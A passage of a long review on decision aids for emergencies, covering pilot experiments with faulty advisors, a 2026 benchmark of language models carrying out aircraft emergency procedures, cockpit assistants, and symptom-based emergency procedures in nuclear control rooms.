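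In six of the 72 flights, the pilot never got the aircraft onto a stable final approach. Four of these involved hurried descents in the urgent scenarios, where the pilots apparently did not foresee how a steep descent would affect the rest of the approach. Descending at high speed widens the next turn, which changes where the aircraft meets the path to the runway. Pilots under pressure find this hard to work out, though a computer can do it in seconds. In five of the six flights, the pilot was not using the program's plan as the main reference.

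Pilots took longer to land with the basic version, which only checked their plans, than with charts alone or with a ready-made plan, and they reported a higher workload while planning. Their own plans were about a minute and a half longer than the ones the researchers supplied. In this experiment, the aid gave pilots another task and didn't help with the hardest part, which was finding a good plan to start from. Such a design may still look safer because the human makes every decision.

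The version with a ready-made plan avoided these drawbacks, but it did not help pilots land significantly faster than paper charts did. The researchers had also written the plans in advance, since no available method could generate them automatically. The main evidence for an advisor here is therefore that pilots had trouble without one, since the experiment did not show that a program could solve the problem.

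It did show how much information such a program would need. In the urgent scenarios, several pilots exceeded the wing flaps' speed limits so they could land sooner. With a damaged aircraft, they generally took more time and flew more cautiously. A plan that suited one emergency would have been unacceptable in another, even at the same airport.

Each pilot also flew one approach in which the program had a wrong model of the damage. The aircraft had trouble turning left, but the program's calculations were based on the opposite. Three of the four pilots who followed its plan flew past the final approach path and had to come back to it, as did two of the eight others. Overshooting with the program added about three minutes and 12 nautical miles compared with flights that did not use it. The bad advice concerned a path that the pilot could correct on the way, so nobody shut down an engine, but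 a three-minute delay could be decisive after a fire.

Faulty suggestions can also affect planning long before an approach. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied a program that helped pilots choose a new route. They started from the problem that any such program has an incomplete model of the world and will be "brittle", failing in situations its designers did not anticipate. One proposed remedy is to have the pilot and the program plan the route together, so that the pilot can catch the program's mistakes.

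That remedy did not reliably work. Pritchett cites a study of a cooperative flight-planning system, apparently this one, in which faulty information from the system led roughly 40 percent of the pilots to choose poor plans. Having the authority to reject a suggestion did not ensure that pilots would examine it closely enough to see what was wrong. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the researchers later repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and monitor flights.

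### Information or instructions

An advisor can tell the pilot what is wrong, what to do about it, or both. The helicopter screen did both when it named the wrong engine, so we cannot tell from that experiment which caused the harm. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder separated the two in a 2001 study of icing, *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Ice on the wing or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but each calls for a different response, and a pilot who chooses the wrong one can make the stall worse.

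Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing condition, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance was greater with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

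The second result complicates the case for advisors, because pilots have the most to gain from advice during unfamiliar failures, when they are also least able to tell whether it is wrong.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. They ranked the automation in each experiment by how much work it took over, from gathering information to carrying out actions. With more automation, people performed better and tended to have a lower workload as long as it worked properly. When it failed, they performed worse, and they were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which is also the difference between Sarter and Schroeder's two displays.

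Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether this trade-off applies to complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they reported that they did not find it in an experiment with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Skilled control room operators have many sources of information and years of training, which participants in a simple laboratory task lack.

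Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the choice of automation and the measure of situation awareness, and pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance. They also suspected that it had too few participants to detect the effect, and noted that the operators' own ratings partly supported the effect. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in 2024 that researchers define automation failure too narrowly.

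Both sides have a point, since a small experiment that finds no effect cannot rule one out, and the meta-analysis summarised which results were statistically significant, which gives little indication of how large the loss would be in a real control room or cockpit. The dispute matters less for cockpit advisors, because the icing and helicopter experiments used trained pilots and both found that wrong advice did harm. These experiments do not establish that harm must grow steadily with each step of automation, but the harm they found is reason enough for designers to be careful about having an aid issue commands.

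### When an advisor is worth having

At best, correct advice prevents every mistake that pilots would otherwise make. Let *u* be the share of pilots who would make a mistake without advice, and *w* the share who make one when the advice is wrong. Even in this best case, the advisor reduces mistakes only if it is wrong in less than *u*/*w* of cases.

In the helicopter experiment, 7 of the 12 pilots at least began the wrong action, so *w* was about 58 percent. If one pilot in ten would mishandle a well-practised failure without help, the advisor would need to be wrong in fewer than 17 percent of cases to be worth having. If half would mishandle a strange failure without help, that limit rises to 86 percent. In practice the limit would be lower, because wrong advice about a strange failure misleads more people. If it misled nine pilots in ten, the limit would be 56 percent.

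The unaided error rates are invented, and the calculation counts every mistake equally, although shutting down the only working engine is far worse than choosing a slow route. The calculation still explains why the same advisor can be a hazard in an ordinary engine failure and a help in a cascade that no checklist covers. It also shows that a single accuracy figure is a weak measure, because an advisor that is right 95 percent of the time overall may get most of its correct answers on failures that pilots could have handled without it.

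Nobody can calculate the limit for a real advisor without knowing how often it is wrong on unusual failures, and Faultfinder's developers had trouble finding enough fault data to test it even on common ones. So it matters very much whether pilots can catch the advisor's errors, because catching them would lower *w*.

One approach is to label each piece of advice with its reliability. In a second experiment, Montano and colleagues gave pilots wrong advice labelled as either low or medium reliability. They concluded that the low label helped pilots discard the advice, though they acknowledged that the experiment had too little statistical power for robust conclusions about accuracy. The medium label made decisions slower and more demanding. The experiment did not test the most dangerous case, which is wrong advice labelled as fully reliable.

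It would be more useful to point the pilot to evidence that could prove the advice wrong. The helicopter screen could have added that engine 2 should be showing low torque, and one look at the gauge would have refuted the diagnosis. Epaion's explanations, by contrast, accounted for the symptoms but did not show how to distinguish its answer from the next most likely one. The reading used to check the advice also has to come from a source that the advisor did not rely on.

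Where no such reading exists, as with the impending rotor blade failure, the pilot has to decide without being able to check the diagnosis. An advisor can still recommend a reversible step, such as reducing power before shutting an engine down, and describe what should happen next if the diagnosis is right. Written procedures already do this for some failures. An advisor that composes its own steps would need a fixed rule requiring this, at least before any action the crew cannot undo.

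## Tests of language models on emergency procedures

Language models start with much broader knowledge than NASA's Faultfinder had, because their training text covers engines, fires and electrical systems in general. In a 2026 benchmark, this knowledge was usually enough for them to cover the critical parts of an emergency procedure, but they often left out other steps. Some of their mistakes came from general knowledge that was wrong for the particular aircraft. There is much less evidence on whether their advice helps a pilot.

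### A simulated cockpit with 73 emergencies

In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models carry out emergency procedures for two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. Each model acts as the pilot who monitors the systems and works the switches, while an imaginary captain flies the aircraft and never intervenes.

The model can read instrument values, such as engine speed, and can read and set controls, such as the fuel selector. It cannot directly see or change some facts, such as whether a fire is still burning. Those facts change only when the model has put the right controls in the right positions, sometimes in the right order.

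The 73 tasks come from 12 procedures in the two aircraft's handbooks. Yuan and colleagues varied details such as which engine fails and how the switches are set at the start. They also turned the handbooks' requirements into 259 safety rules. Some rules forbid an action under certain conditions, such as restoring electrical power during a fire. Others forbid an action throughout the task, such as shutting down the working engine. Still others require an early step, such as setting the best gliding speed after an engine failure.

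The safety-gated success rate is the share of runs in which the model reaches every goal without breaking any safety rule. A violation counts even if the model later undoes the unsafe action, and the simulator does not alert the model to violations. Each model attempted every task three times, for a total of 219 runs per model.

### An electrical fire, step by step

One of the Cessna tasks starts with an electrical fire warning. The table compares the handbook's solution with a failed run by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

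| Handbook solution | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Turn off the standby battery | Left it armed |
| Turn off the master switch, close the vents, and turn off cabin heat and air | Did so |
| Use the fire extinguisher | Did so |
| Turn off the avionics and the remaining electrical equipment | Did so |
| Check that the fire warning has gone out | Checked, and found it still on |
| Open the vents to clear the smoke | Opened them during the fire, which broke a safety rule |
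| Restore electrical power | Restored most of it during the fire, which broke another rule |
| Finish the task | Finished with the warning still on |

The model left the standby battery on, writing that it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation", so the simulated fire could not go out. The model then checked the warning panel five times and got the same result each time, but wrote that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things". The Air Transat 236 crew made a similar mistake when they attributed correct fuel readings to a computer error.

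A checklist that senses switch positions, like the Boeing 777's, would have shown the battery step as unfinished. Electrical fires were among the hardest tasks for the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 14 of 30 runs, and nine of the 12 models never succeeded.

### How often the models succeeded

GPT-5.6-sol had the highest success rate overall, at 72.6 percent. These are the results for the top four models and the lowest-scoring one:

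| Model | Successful runs | Tasks passed in all three runs | Success rate cubed | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 38% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 21% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 20% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 15% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 79.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol passed 53.4 percent of tasks three times in a row. If every run had the same 72.6 percent chance of success, independent of the others, it would have passed only about 38 percent (0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726), so its failures cluster on particular tasks.

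The model's results were not completely predictable, however. The percentages correspond to 159 successful runs and 39 tasks that the model passed every time. On the other 34 tasks, it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs. It passed none of those tasks three times, so it must have passed at least 21 of them once or twice, handling the same emergency correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. A crew could learn not to use an advisor for failures that it always gets wrong, but errors that occur in only some runs are harder to plan for.

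A model's overall ranking poorly predicts how well it handles a particular failure. GPT-5.6-sol passed all six runs with an engine fire in the Cessna but only one of 12 in the Piper. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ranked lower overall, passed eight of its 12 runs in the Piper.

Across all the models, 1,604 of 2,628 runs failed, mostly because the model missed a goal rather than because it broke a safety rule. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model reached every goal that the researchers had classed as critical but missed at least one other. A model reached every goal but broke a safety rule in only 20 runs, so the safety rules lowered the average success rate by less than one percentage point.

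This makes it hard to judge whether the best model is accurate enough. In the earlier example of a well-practised failure, an advisor was worth having only if it was wrong in fewer than 17 percent of cases. GPT-5.6-sol would exceed that limit if every failed run counted as wrong advice (27 percent), but would fall well below it if only safety violations counted (3 percent). Neither count is quite right, because some mistakes matter more than others. Leaving the cabin heat off after an electrical fire fails the run but may not matter much, while missing a battery switch can keep the fire burning.

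### Dropped steps and plausible mistakes

Yuan and colleagues reviewed all 557 failed runs by four models that showed their reasoning. GPT-5.6-sol was not one of the four. The most common fault was inconsistent execution, which occurred in 54 percent of these runs. In most such cases, the model skipped a step without explanation, although it had carried out that step in another run of the same procedure.

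A separate count covered all 12 models, which attempted each task three times. In 44 to 89 percent of cases where a model omitted a step, depending on the model, it carried out that step in at least one of its other two attempts. Lack of knowledge cannot explain most of these omissions. A written checklist prevents many of them by showing every step every time.

In 39 percent of the reviewed runs, the model gave a reason for an action that contradicted the handbook. At least three of the four models gave the same kinds of reasons for these actions:

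| Failure | Handbook | What the models did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in a Piper engine | Open the cowl flap, a panel that controls cooling air | Closed it | Less air would starve the fire |
| Piper propeller turning too fast | Reduce throttle and airspeed, and keep the engine running | Shut the engine down | The device that controls propeller speed had failed |
| Electrical fire in the Cessna | Open the vents only when the fire is out | Opened them with the fire warning on | The smoke had to be cleared |
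| High voltage or a failed alternator in the Cessna | Turn off the first avionics switch | Left it on | The crew needed radios and navigation |

These reasons would sound sensible to someone who did not know the aircraft. The propeller case is especially worrying because the pilot would lose an engine that could still produce power. Similarly plausible advice led some pilots in the helicopter experiment to shut down a working engine.

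More capable models seem to improve less on mistakes they give a reason for than on dropped steps. From the weakest of the four models to the strongest, missed goals and broken rules with no stated reason fell from 526 to 114, while those with a stated reason stayed between 117 and 164. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40 percent of runs on 20 tasks from the procedures where the shared reasons appeared, and in 80 percent on 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard. The researchers chose the first group after studying the failures, so the true gap may be smaller.

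Shared mistakes also make a second model less useful as a safety check. If both models have learned that less air means less fire, the second will approve closing the cowl flap. The handbook would be a better check because it directly contradicts that advice.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The models had no handbook text or way to search for a checklist, and were instructed to recall the procedures from their own knowledge. The 72.6 percent figure therefore measures memory as well as the ability to carry out a procedure. An advisor given the right page would probably do better, though it is hard to predict how much. The page should correct the mistake about the cowl flap, but it might not stop a model from skipping steps it can already recall or explaining away an active fire warning.

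Aviation knowledge alone was a poor predictor of performance in the simulated cockpit. Six of the models also answered 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions and got between 74 and 89 percent right. Their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12 to 59 percent, and they ranked in a different order. Qwen3.5-397B scored about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the questions but succeeded less than half as often in the cockpit.

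The choice of tasks also favours fixed procedures. Every task has a handbook procedure that fits, and nearly all involve a single failure. The simulator's warning panel also identifies the electrical fire, which a real aircraft's may not do. An adaptive advisor would be most useful when several failures interact or when no checklist applies, and the benchmark tests neither situation. Its results are good evidence against replacing a suitable checklist with a model's memory, but they provide little evidence about a cascade like the one on Qantas Flight 32.

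No human took part either, and developers have released newer models since the test.

### Advice drawn from the manual

An advisor can look up the relevant parts of the manual before it answers. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Stanford University for a simulated Airbus A320neo. The advisor starts when a master warning or caution appears or when the pilot asks a question. It collects the flight data and every ECAM message, then searches the aircraft's manuals, which it has divided into short overlapping passages. It sends the ten passages closest in meaning to the situation to a language model, GPT-4o, along with the weather and a list of nearby airports. The model writes a short recommendation.

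This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model reviewed text to work from, but the pilot reads new text that nobody has reviewed. The search can also miss important text, such as a caution about fuel leaks that might not be among the ten passages because it is in a different chapter from the fuel imbalance procedure and uses different words. A program that found the right page and displayed it unchanged would show the pilot only reviewed text, but it could still miss the caution.

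Schlichting and colleagues demonstrated the system in two scenarios. In the first, the pilot noticed a fuel imbalance on a flight from Miami to San Francisco and activated the assistant. It identified a possible leak and ranked the airports where the aircraft could land. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed during the final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The assistant advised the pilot to continue the landing, because more systems might fail if the flight went on.

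Three professional pilots flew both scenarios and commented on the advice. They particularly liked the comparison of airports, and an A320 pilot said other systems did not bring this information together. They wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing, and they wanted it to have more information about runway directions and temporary notices to pilots.

The pilots who followed the advice resolved the situations faster, though Schlichting and colleagues caution that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. With three pilots, the difference could easily be due to skill or chance. The researchers did not measure how often the search found the right passages or how often the advice was wrong, or compare the assistant with ECAM alone. The demonstration therefore shows that a model can combine ECAM messages, manuals and weather during a simulated flight, but not that its advice would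 make a crew safer. Schlichting and colleagues said they were running a larger quantitative study in general aviation, where pilots often have less training.

A language model can also have a smaller role, changing how the pilot receives instructions. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), researchers wrote the checklist instructions in advance, and a model chose what form to present them in and how much information to give. In virtual reality, eight pilots tried the model's guidance, guidance in randomly chosen forms, and no guidance. A model in this role has less opportunity to invent a wrong action, but it cannot help when the checklist does not fit the situation.

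### Recommendations and continuous hints

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) examined how pilots choose where to land when a flight cannot reach its destination, a decision that checklists leave largely to the crew. The researchers divided 32 airline pilots into four groups of eight. Every group had a map and a table showing the weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel for nearby airports. The first group had only these. The second also received up to three recommended airports when an emergency occurred. The third received no recommendations but saw coloured highlights throughout the flight that marked possible problems at each airport. The fourth saw the highlights during normal flight and received the recommendations in an emergency.

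The recommendations came from a formula the researchers had tuned by hand, so the experiment tested ways of giving advice rather than a language model. In the last of three scenarios, Hamburg airport closed because of a power failure and the program recommended nearby Hanover. The recommendation had a hidden flaw because the program ignored traffic, and many other aircraft were also diverting to Hanover. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic. The last column is from an earlier scenario with an engine failure.

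| Aid | Pilots who chose Hanover | Average time saved after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Map and table only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 s |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 | 99 s |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 s |

The researchers had told the pilots that the program ignored anything not shown in the table, but most of those given recommendations still overlooked the traffic. The difference between one pilot and six is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 one-sided, about 0.04 two-sided). The differences among the three versions with advice could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that continuous highlights mislead fewer pilots than recommendations.

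The highlights could mislead pilots too. The program marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative. Many pilots knew that the runways were safe but found the colour hard to ignore. An aid can therefore influence a decision through the information it shows, even when it doesn't recommend anything.

Zhang and colleagues expected continuous support to help pilots prepare before an emergency. This seemed to work best when a passenger had a heart attack, because some pilots had already picked an airport for an urgent landing. In that scenario, pilots with both continuous support and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Preparation helped less after the engine failure, because the pilots had to secure the engine first and the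 aircraft had moved a long way by the time they chose an airport. A cascade of failures would keep pilots busy for longer, so an advisor would have to keep updating its plan while they worked.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the greatest benefit was having the information in one place, which the map and table provided without any AI. After the engine failure, all three groups with advice decided faster than the group without it, although the difference was not quite significant for the group given only recommendations. There was no clear difference in the other two scenarios. Seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly what the program had taken into account, such as whether its stopping distance allowed for a technical failure. Only three asked why it recommended a particular airport. A list of the factors included and left out may be more useful to a crew than an explanation of how the program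 works.

### A chatbot or a dashboard

Pilots facing cascading failures also have to find and combine information, and a chatbot may not be the best way to do that. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot based on GPT-4o with a dashboard of charts and tables. They had 134 managers, mostly from manufacturing companies, use one or the other to answer questions about the same simulated factory data. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the harder ones involved comparing and combining more information.

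| Task | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 81 s | 118 s | 93% | 86% |
| Middle | 209 s | 181 s | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 380 s | 339 s | 47% | 50% |

The chatbot was clearly faster only on the easiest task. It was also more accurate on that task, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference in accuracy is statistically significant. On the two harder tasks, the differences in time and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

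The managers reported less mental effort with the chatbot in all three tasks, although its advantage shrank as the tasks became harder. On the hardest task, they found the chatbot easier to use but were no faster or more accurate with it. An operator might therefore overestimate how much such an aid helps. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard is better for complex comparisons because the information stays in view, and they recommend combining it with a chatbot. This combination would also suit a cockpit, where a pilot should not have to scroll back through a conversation to find out which systems have failed.

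The study is indirect evidence about emergencies. The participants were not plant operators, the data did not change while they worked, and nobody faced a dangerous failure. The participants also all did the tasks in the same order, so the effects of difficulty and practice are hard to separate.

An experiment with a simulated chemical plant comes closer to a cascade. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups. The first had the basic alarm system. The second also had a filter that removed less important alarms, the third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of these and an AI advisor. In the hardest scenario, participants faced a flood of alarms and, for 18 minutes, had to keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague in the plant could repair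 the cooling system.

This design can separate the benefit of AI advice from the benefit of better alarms and procedures. Amazu and colleagues used the data mainly to study which of an operator's actions predict a successful response. None of their groups had an AI advisor without the other aids, so the design does not test an advisor as a replacement for procedures.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an AI aid for the same type of plant. The aid identifies the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds and shows a shortened version of the procedure, which the operator must acknowledge before following. An early warning gives the operator more time, but there may be fewer abnormal readings to check the diagnosis against.

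### Cockpit assistants shown in 2026

Some developers are now building software for the planning tasks that checklists leave to pilots. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, is named after a decision method that many airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The software helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify uncertainties, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Kairós says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that the crew can trace the software's reasoning.

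These are the company's descriptions, not test results. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is still working on its first AI rules, chose the product as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a September 2026 competition. Conference visitors voted for the winners, so a medal would not be evidence of safety. Leaving the decision to the pilot did not prevent the mistakes over Hanover.

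Other products have little to do with managing failures. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) describes Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to help light aircraft avoid collisions, and Merlin Pilot, which is meant to act as a virtual safety pilot and eventually fly the aircraft itself.

Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* names documentation and pilot assistance as the first applications. "Pilot assistance" could mean anything from displaying the right page of a manual to recommending an action, and the crew would still be reading reviewed text only if the system displayed the manual.

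## Nuclear control rooms and procedures that need no diagnosis

Most cockpit aids can help only after a pilot or a computer has identified the failure. For about four decades, nuclear plants have used emergency procedures based on the plant's condition, so crews can protect the reactor before they know what went wrong. In simulator studies, crews using these procedures avoided core damage even in complicated emergencies. But they often still had to diagnose problems themselves, and false instrument readings seriously delayed them.

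### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Steam generators remove heat from the reactor's cooling water, so that water became hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

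A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They also expected a leak to lower both the pressure and the water level in the pressurizer, but water flowing towards the open valve kept the pressurizer full while steam formed elsewhere in the system. Their training had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. This would have been the right response to too much water, but the reactor was running out of water, and about half of the core melted.

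The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause, and it examined what had confused the operators. It also blamed deficient training, which left the staff "unprepared for the events that took place".

Emergency procedures at the time were event-based. Operators first had to decide which accident they had, such as a broken pipe, and then open the procedure for it. If they chose wrongly, following the procedure correctly could do harm, and a procedure written for one fault was of limited use when there were two. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made new procedures part of its action plan. NRC's *Task I.C Operating Procedures* lists short-term work on accident analysis and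 procedure revision, including for small coolant leaks.

### Safety functions in order of priority

The new procedures were symptom-based, meaning that operators enter them from observed plant conditions and don't need to diagnose the cause. At plants with Westinghouse reactors, the crew works roughly as follows:

1. After the reactor shuts down, the crew opens a common entry procedure and checks that the automatic safety systems have worked.
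2. The crew compares readings such as pressure, water level and radiation with listed patterns, which lead to a recovery procedure for a broad type of accident.
3. Meanwhile, one person, usually the shift technical advisor, monitors six safety functions. A short decision diagram for each function gives it a colour: green, yellow, orange or red.
4. If a function turns red, the crew leaves the recovery procedure and restores that function. If several are red, the crew starts with the highest on the list. Orange functions come next, and yellow ones can wait.
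5. Once the function is safe, the crew goes back to the procedure it left.

| Priority | Safety function | What the crew has to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | The nuclear chain reaction stays stopped |
| 2 | Core cooling | Water keeps the fuel cool |
| 3 | Heat sink | Heat can leave the cooling water, normally through the steam generators |
| 4 | Vessel integrity | The reactor vessel does not cool too fast under high pressure |
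| 5 | Containment | The building holds in pressure and radioactive material |
| 6 | Inventory | The cooling system holds the right amount of water |

There are six functions, each with up to three abnormal colours, so the procedures have to cover at most 18 conditions, however many faults cause them. A Boeing 747 has more than 100,000 possible pairs of alerts.

The procedures still require some diagnosis. The recovery procedures in step 2 deal with particular types of accident, and the crew has to reach the right one. If it doesn't, monitoring the safety functions gives the crew a way to protect the reactor.

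### Two faults at once

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, analysed 38 simulator runs at two plants, with up to 11 crews from each. In one scenario, the steam generators lost all their feedwater, and then the pressurizer's relief valve began to leak. The same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island.

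The loss of feedwater threatened the heat sink, so the crew began the procedure for restoring it. The procedure required them to open the relief valve briefly to lower the pressure, and the valve leaked after they closed it. Another step blocked the automatic start of safety injection, the pumps that add emergency water to the reactor. The block prevented a false start later, when the crew would lower the pressure in the steam generators so that weaker pumps could fill them.

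Pressure and water level in the reactor system then fell because water was leaking out and the recovery work was cooling the remaining water, which made it contract. The heat sink procedure had no step for finding a leak, so crews had to judge whether cooling alone could explain the drop. Most worked out that it couldn't and closed a second valve to stop the leak.

If a crew missed the leak, the loss of water would eventually bring conditions to a written limit, such as a low level in the reactor vessel, and another procedure would apply. Roth and colleagues concluded that the procedures would have prevented serious core damage even without the right diagnosis.

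However, waiting for that limit used up safety margin. The crew could have started safety injection by hand much earlier, but this might have delayed the return of feedwater. The only guidance was a caution that injection might be necessary "if conditions degrade". Most crews at the first plant did not realise that the decision was theirs, and most waited for a more explicit limit. Symptom-based procedures can therefore handle two unrelated faults without a checklist for that combination, but they may respond late when restoring one function interferes with another.

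### When crews had to leave the text

At the second plant, crews faced a version of the scenario in which they restored the feedwater. The rules then returned them to their previous procedure, which included closing the valves that were now supplying the steam generators. This would have cut off the water again, and all eight crews that reached the step skipped it.

The same procedure called for safety injection if the pressure was too low. All seven crews that reached this step skipped it too, because they thought cooling explained the low pressure. Five were right, but in the other two cases the relief valve was still leaking. Another crew had no leak but started the injection because it followed a written limit exactly. The right action depended on why the pressure was falling, so neither following the procedure nor overriding it was reliably correct.

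In another pair of scenarios, water from the reactor leaked into a low-pressure system outside the containment building. Both plants had a procedure for this leak, but only the second plant had another emergency procedure that directed crews to it. Even there, eight of the nine crews analysed could not reach it by following the instructions. The step that led to it had crews check for radiation in a neighbouring building. Six crews passed that step before any radiation appeared, two had already left the procedure by a different route, and no rule directed any of the eight back to the step.

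Seven of the nine crews still decided to isolate the affected equipment, five of them based on their own diagnosis. They had noticed, for example, that the pressurizer was losing water faster than conditions inside containment could explain.

One crew got caught in a loop between two procedures. Pressure was rising slightly, so the leak procedure sent them to a second procedure, for turning off the emergency pumps. With most pumps off, the pressure fell, and the second procedure sent them back to the first. The pumps could only just keep up with the leak, so this could have continued indefinitely. The shift technical advisor suggested leaving the pump off so that the pressure would keep falling and they could get past the step that restarted the loop. An expert later said it would have been better to restart the pumps and ignore the instruction to switch procedures.

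In each scenario, about one crew in ten failed to identify the source of the problem. Roth and colleagues consider three responses: write more detailed procedures, accept the existing ones because they prevent core damage, or help operators diagnose what the procedures miss. They favour the third because no writer can foresee every order in which symptoms might appear. Their evidence supports this, although a simpler remedy for the radiation problem is software with fixed rules, which could keep checking for radiation after the crew has passed that step and offer the procedure when it detects any.

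### False readings at Halden and in the United States

The Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested how well these procedures work when instruments are missing or wrong. Fourteen licensed crews from one plant took part in a study to check human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* reports how the crews performed in simple and complicated versions of two accidents, though only ten crews provided results for the second.

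| Task | Complication | Crews that missed the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate a steam generator with a burst tube | None | 1 of 14 |
| Find and isolate a steam generator with a burst tube | Broken steam line and no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Respond to a leaking relief valve | Indicator shows "open" | 0 of 7 |
| Respond to a leaking relief valve | Indicator shows "closed" | 7 of 7 |
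| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | None | 0 of 10 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Two of three level gauges read too high | 7 of 10 |

Radiation is the usual sign of a burst tube, because radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system. Without that reading, all the crews eventually found the cause, but most did not reach the right procedure by its written entry condition. They worked out the cause mainly from the rising water level in one steam generator.

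The relief valve task repeated the misleading indication from Three Mile Island. Crews had five minutes to respond while their procedure directed their attention elsewhere. The result shows that symptom-based procedures had not made a false valve indication easy to catch. Clearer signs of the leak would have appeared later, so the crews would not necessarily have repeated the accident.

In the last scenario, the crews had to use bleed and feed, which means pumping cold water into the reactor and releasing hot water through the relief valves. The procedure required this once the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 percent. Two gauges stayed just above 12 percent while the water kept falling, so they could never show that the condition had been met.

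Of the three crews that started in time, only one did so because its reactor operator noticed the false gauges and persuaded the supervisor to act. The other two met a different condition for starting, high pressure in the reactor, partly by accident. One had started safety injection early without instruction, and the other had failed to carry out a step correctly. Counting all three as successes makes the procedure look better than it was.

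Two of the late crews suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore another water supply, which the researchers had made impossible. In one of them, the supervisor disagreed with the operators' suspicions. The other five crews did not recognise the problem before the steam generators ran dry, though two of them had the level trends on screen.

All seven late crews started bleed and feed between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators had emptied, in time to prevent core damage. By then, the false readings were easier to spot because they had become flat lines. Reactor pressure also normally rises past its limit once the steam generators are dry. This second condition for starting bleed and feed uses a different measurement, so a false level reading cannot block it.

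The failure rates are not estimates for real plants, because the researchers made some scenarios deliberately difficult, set strict time limits and left one operator out of the normal team. The sample was also small. Seven failures among 14 crews are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 23 to 77 percent. The contrast between the simple and complicated versions is better evidence, especially for the relief valve, where the two versions differed only in the indicator.

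*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a later study of four crews at a US plant, describes a scenario in which three of the four backup feedwater pumps failed and the fourth showed full flow. None of its water reached the steam generators, because somebody had left a valve in the wrong position and the control room had no indicator for it. The plant computer judged the heat sink by that flow reading, so the function did not turn red. Crews who monitor safety functions don't need to identify the fault, but they still depend on sensors that measure what they need to know.

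Another US scenario resembled a cascade of failures in a cockpit. A failed electrical panel set off many alarms and forced the crew to control several systems by hand. An unrelated fault then stopped the cooling water for the seals of the main reactor pumps. After recognising this, the crew had one minute to stop the pumps. The researchers ranked this task as harder than handling a burst tube partly hidden by other water flows.

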